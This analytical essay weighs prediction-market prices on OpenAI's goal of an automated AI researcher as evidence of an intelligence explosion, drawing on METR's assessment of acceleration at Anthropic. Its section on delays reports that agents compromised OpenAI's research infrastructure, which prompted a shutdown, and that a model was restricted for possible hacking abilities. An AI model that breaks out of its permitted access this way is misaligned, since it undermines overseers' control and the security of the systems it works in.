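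Traders on Manifold were more cautious in the spring. On 25 March 2026, the market *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* had 44 traders and stood at 60% for before 2030. The AI only has to beat the average human researcher working without AI, in just one area of AI research. That estimate is older than all the forecasts above, so it is weak evidence of how traders would react to the November estimates.

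### Reasons for delay

OpenAI's agents still needed a lot of human steering in 2026, especially on complex tasks. The company expects the parts of the work that are hardest to automate to increasingly hold back progress as agents take over more of the rest. Compute may also become a tighter limit, because faster researchers want to run more experiments.

Safety problems have already interrupted the work. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. From 7 August, it restricted Astra further because of the model's possible hacking abilities.

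The two weeks lost directly were only about 2% of the time between that July and the end of March 2028. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the August restrictions, but researchers made up about 85% of that drop by moving to other models. Still, an automated researcher will probably need OpenAI's most capable models, which are the most likely to trigger restrictions.

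Longer interruptions are possible if safety work falls behind. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as its developers intend, and it has promised to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. If OpenAI cannot trust a model to stay within its instructions, it will be reluctant to let the model run research projects for months.

A political slowdown is also possible. Clark reproduces a statement in which signatories, including senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a trader cannot apply their forecast to a market without that assumption unless they adjust it.

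Suppose a trader sees a 20% chance of a slowdown, and a 75% chance that OpenAI's system exists in time without one but only a 25% chance with one. The overall chance is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 65%. This seems reasonable for a supervised researcher, but would be too high for one that needs no people. Using 65% instead of 50% in the earlier table raises the claim market's price from 55% to 63% and the evidence market's price from 28% to 35%.

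## Reading the prices as a sign of an intelligence explosion

A price on OpenAI's 2028 goal is a forecast about one company, but it might also give early warning of an intelligence explosion. Automated research could set off self-reinforcing progress, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls a recursive feedback loop. Many copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel, around the clock, for as long as there was compute. If an explosion has to start this way, a market on whether research will be automated by a given date would show, while there is still time to prepare, how likely traders think the first step is.

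Drew suggests in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on AI in general may similarly hold clues to what people who follow the field closely expect. How strongly meeting OpenAI's goals would point to an intelligence explosion depends on how much more likely OpenAI would be to meet them if an explosion were coming than if one weren't.

### What a YES or a NO would be worth

Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 200 have an explosion and 800 do not. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

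An AI intern that helps with well-defined tasks could easily exist without an intelligence explosion following, so suppose OpenAI meets the intern goal in 95% of the 200 worlds with an explosion and 70% of the 800 without one. OpenAI then meets the goal in 190 worlds with an explosion and 560 without. If the market resolves YES, the chance of an explosion is 190 ÷ 750, or about 25%. OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 should therefore have raised this person's estimate by only five points, from 20% to 25%, even if they accepted it completely.

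The 2028 goal separates the worlds better. If OpenAI meets it in 90% of explosion worlds and 30% of others, a YES leaves 180 worlds with an explosion and 240 without, and the chance rises to 43%. A NO leaves 20 and 560, and the chance falls to about 3%. In symbols, with E for an explosion:

P(E | YES) = P(YES | E) × P(E) ÷ P(YES)

Before the market resolves, a sensible estimate of the probability of an intelligence explosion is an average of 43% and 3%, with the market price as the weight on 43%. A price of 42% gives the original 20%, because this person already expected OpenAI to succeed in 420 of the 1,000 worlds. A price of 60% gives 27%. Each ten-point rise in the price raises the estimate by about four points, provided the reader trusts the price and the news behind the rise matters only because it makes the goal more likely. If the price rose because OpenAI had loosened its definition,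 the reader should not change the estimate.

The 90% also depends on the explosion coming soon. If the original 20% included explosions as late as 2040, many of them would begin well after OpenAI had missed its date. If we lower the 90% to 60% for this reason, a YES raises the chance of an explosion to only 33%, and a NO lowers it to 12.5%.

### When a company's word is enough

Those figures treat the market as a perfect detector of the system. A market that resolves on OpenAI's claim is a worse one, because OpenAI might announce success without having the system. The illustrative figures for the 2028 goal gave such a market an 81% chance of YES if the system existed and a 30% chance if it did not. For a market that required outside evidence, they were 51% and 4%. Combining them with the example above gives the following chances of an explosion, starting again from 20%:

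| What the reader learns | After YES | After NO |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system really exists | 43% | 3% |
| How the market on OpenAI's claim resolved | 29% | 10% |
| How the market on outside evidence resolved | 39% | 14% |

A claim raises the probability by nine points instead of 23. A YES in the market on outside evidence is a much stronger sign, but a NO is only weakly reassuring, since it often means only that the judges had too little evidence. The table also assumes that OpenAI would be equally open in every scenario, but a company whose AI had begun to improve itself very quickly might have more reason than usual to keep quiet.

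In Manifold's market on whether OpenAI would hint at or claim AGI, one trader complained that the criteria allowed a YES even if OpenAI only wanted to get out of a contract. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* resolves YES on OpenAI's announcement alone. It showed 26% for "Before 2028" on 3 April 2026. Someone who read only the title could mistake this for the probability that OpenAI will achieve AGI before 2028.

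### Why automated research might not lead to an explosion

The 30% in the example is the probability that OpenAI builds its researcher and no explosion follows. One possible reason is a shortage of compute, since faster thinking does not supply more chips for experiments.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. With compute fixed, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so researchers who worked 100 times as fast would improve algorithms only 10 times as fast. Cotra applies the model to METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. Because larger training runs also contribute to progress, doubling the overall pace means improving algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast, which requires researchers to work four to nine times as fast.

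Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, Cotra thinks doubling the pace of progress now takes a speedup nearer tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. On these numbers, a tenfold gain in labour has doubled the pace of progress, so limited compute has greatly reduced the gain but not prevented the doubling. AI might also ease the compute limit by helping researchers avoid wasted experiments. Chan and colleagues cite early work in which AI systems sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks.

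The tasks left to people also limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people took as long as ever over the rest, research could go at most ten times as fast. Even that would be extraordinary, and the limit would rise to a hundredfold if AI's share reached 99%. AI's share is less likely to keep rising, though, if the remaining tasks are ones that people choose to keep, such as approving a large training run.

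The hardest disagreement is about diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of AI capability makes AI research twice as fast, and the first takes 12 months. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. An infinite series of these doublings would fit into four years, though some physical limit would end it before then. If each doubling needs 2.5 times as much work, the second takes 15 months and the third nearly 19, so progress slows down even though AI is doing all of the research.

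*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. That counts against an early slowdown, though *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

### Manifold's markets on the explosion itself

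Someone interested in an intelligence explosion could look at markets directly about one instead of those on OpenAI's goals. *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* and *Software Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* have had a handful of traders each. *5-Year Superexponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* had one, who had apparently bet Ṁ5.

| Market | What must happen | Price | Traders | As of |
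|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion before 2035 | AGI, then rapid and sustained self-improvement | 78% | 15 | 30 October 2025 |
| Software explosion by 2040 | 100-fold software gain in five years, with AI doing most of the research | 66% | 7 | 7 February 2026 |
| Superexponential explosion by 2040 | Five years of shrinking doubling times, driven largely by AI | 48% | 1 | 15 December 2025 |

The market with the earliest deadline has the highest price, which is possible only because the definitions differ. Manifold's criteria for the 2035 market are fairly permissive. They allow limited human assistance and require only clear signs by the deadline that AI is on the way to superintelligence.

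The software market doesn't count progress that comes mainly from buying more hardware. Its 100-fold gain averages about 2.5-fold a year, which could be a steady rate, so it matters that the market also requires AI to supply roughly 50–80% of the research "brainpower" at leading laboratories. If AI makes researchers two to five times as productive but people still do most of the research, the market resolves NO. It also resolves NO if the cause of the progress is unclear. Cotra's tenfold estimate for Anthropic is already above that range, though it doesn't show that AI is doing most of the thinking.

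The superexponential market requires at least five continuous years of accelerating growth, so the explosion in the example above, which is over within four years, would not count. A trader who expected an explosion that fast might reasonably bet on NO.

### How far to trust these prices

The 2035 market stood at 59% in January 2025, with 12 traders, and at 78% that October, with 15. The rise might reflect AI progress that year, or a single person's bet. In a pool that starts with 100 YES and 100 NO shares at 50%, one bet of about Ṁ68 moves the price from 59% to 78%, and Manifold offers new users Ṁ1,000 to start trading.

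Other traders have little reason to correct such a price. Someone who believes the true chance is 60% could buy NO shares at Ṁ0.22, each worth Ṁ0.40 on average. The expected profit is 82%, but it takes more than nine years to arrive, so the return is only about 7% a year. The same mana could earn more in a market that closes next month. Play money may also be worth little after an intelligence explosion, which reduces the reward for correctly predicting one.

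Whoever resolves these markets must then decide what a reasonable, well-informed observer would think, possibly 14 years after the question was written. In the AGI market whose creator had deleted their account, a trader proposed that Manifold auction off markets with no active owner.

Forecasting sites are usually judged on calibration, meaning that about 70% of all the questions priced at 70% should resolve YES. Good calibration across Manifold would be some reason to trust its prices in general, but a much weaker reason to trust the intelligence explosion markets, because only resolved questions enter the calculation and these may not resolve until the 2030s. A site could also be well calibrated overall while its smallest and longest-running markets were badly wrong.

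A single careless bet distorts the price less in a larger market. *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* had 225 traders on 19 April 2026. But some traders on Manifold are not people. An account that described itself as three Claude agents commented on that market's page. If many accounts run on the same few models, a market will have fewer independent opinions than its number of traders suggests.

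### A correct price that missed the event

Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* had 38 traders on 25 March 2026 and stood at 3% both then and on 19 April. The Riemann hypothesis is a famous unsolved problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. One commenter put OpenAI's chance for the year below one in 100,000, but added that it was "not worth parking mana here for that long". Even a trader who was certain of NO would have earned only about 3% by the end of the year by buying it at Ṁ0.97.

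On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The market should resolve NO, because Manifold's rules require that if another organisation publishes a valid proof first.

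The traders who bet on NO were right, but the price would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge how soon AI would do mathematics at this level, because the question covered only OpenAI. OpenAI was not far behind, since the 722 manuscripts it announced on 6 October included one on a related problem, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). A market on OpenAI's automated researcher has the same limitation, because another company could start an intelligence explosion first.

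Broader forecasts did not do well either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that the forecast on the site Metaculus was still for a proof around 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. He acknowledges that many forecasters there rarely update their numbers, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier.

Prices on real-money markets for someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 then rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low and the jump was an overreaction. If markets on AI research behave the same way, prices will move mostly after the warning would have been useful.

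### Measuring the acceleration directly

The alternative is to measure what is happening inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using them in combination, because none of them tracks automation perfectly. Several would bear on the disputes above:

- **Compute efficiency** is how much less compute a given benchmark score requires each year. A large and sustained improvement is what an explosion driven by software should produce.
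- **Comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams** on the same research tasks would show whether people still add anything.
- **Permission lists** record which actions AI systems may take without human approval, and so which tasks people have kept.
- **The capital share of research spending** would rise if companies were replacing staff with compute.

These figures would be more informative than a price, but most require companies' cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some similar ones. Neither has said at what values of these figures it would limit automation, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

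The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. The doubling it found applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

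The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

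METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but much less certain that AI was the main cause. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking. It is also unclear how far the result applies to work that is hard to score. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own finding that AI capabilities have accelerated on several measures.

Even so, this is better evidence about an explosion than any of the Manifold prices, because METR used data on unreleased models that traders outside Anthropic could not see. Mowshowitz notes that the results for public models alone could instead reflect one sudden jump with no lasting change in pace. He also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal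 data that its research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In the filing for its share offering, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

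In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. The November assessment describes something close to that. The pace of progress had already doubled, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers did see "signs of life" of that ability. A market on OpenAI's automated researcher would then still have had almost 17 months to run.
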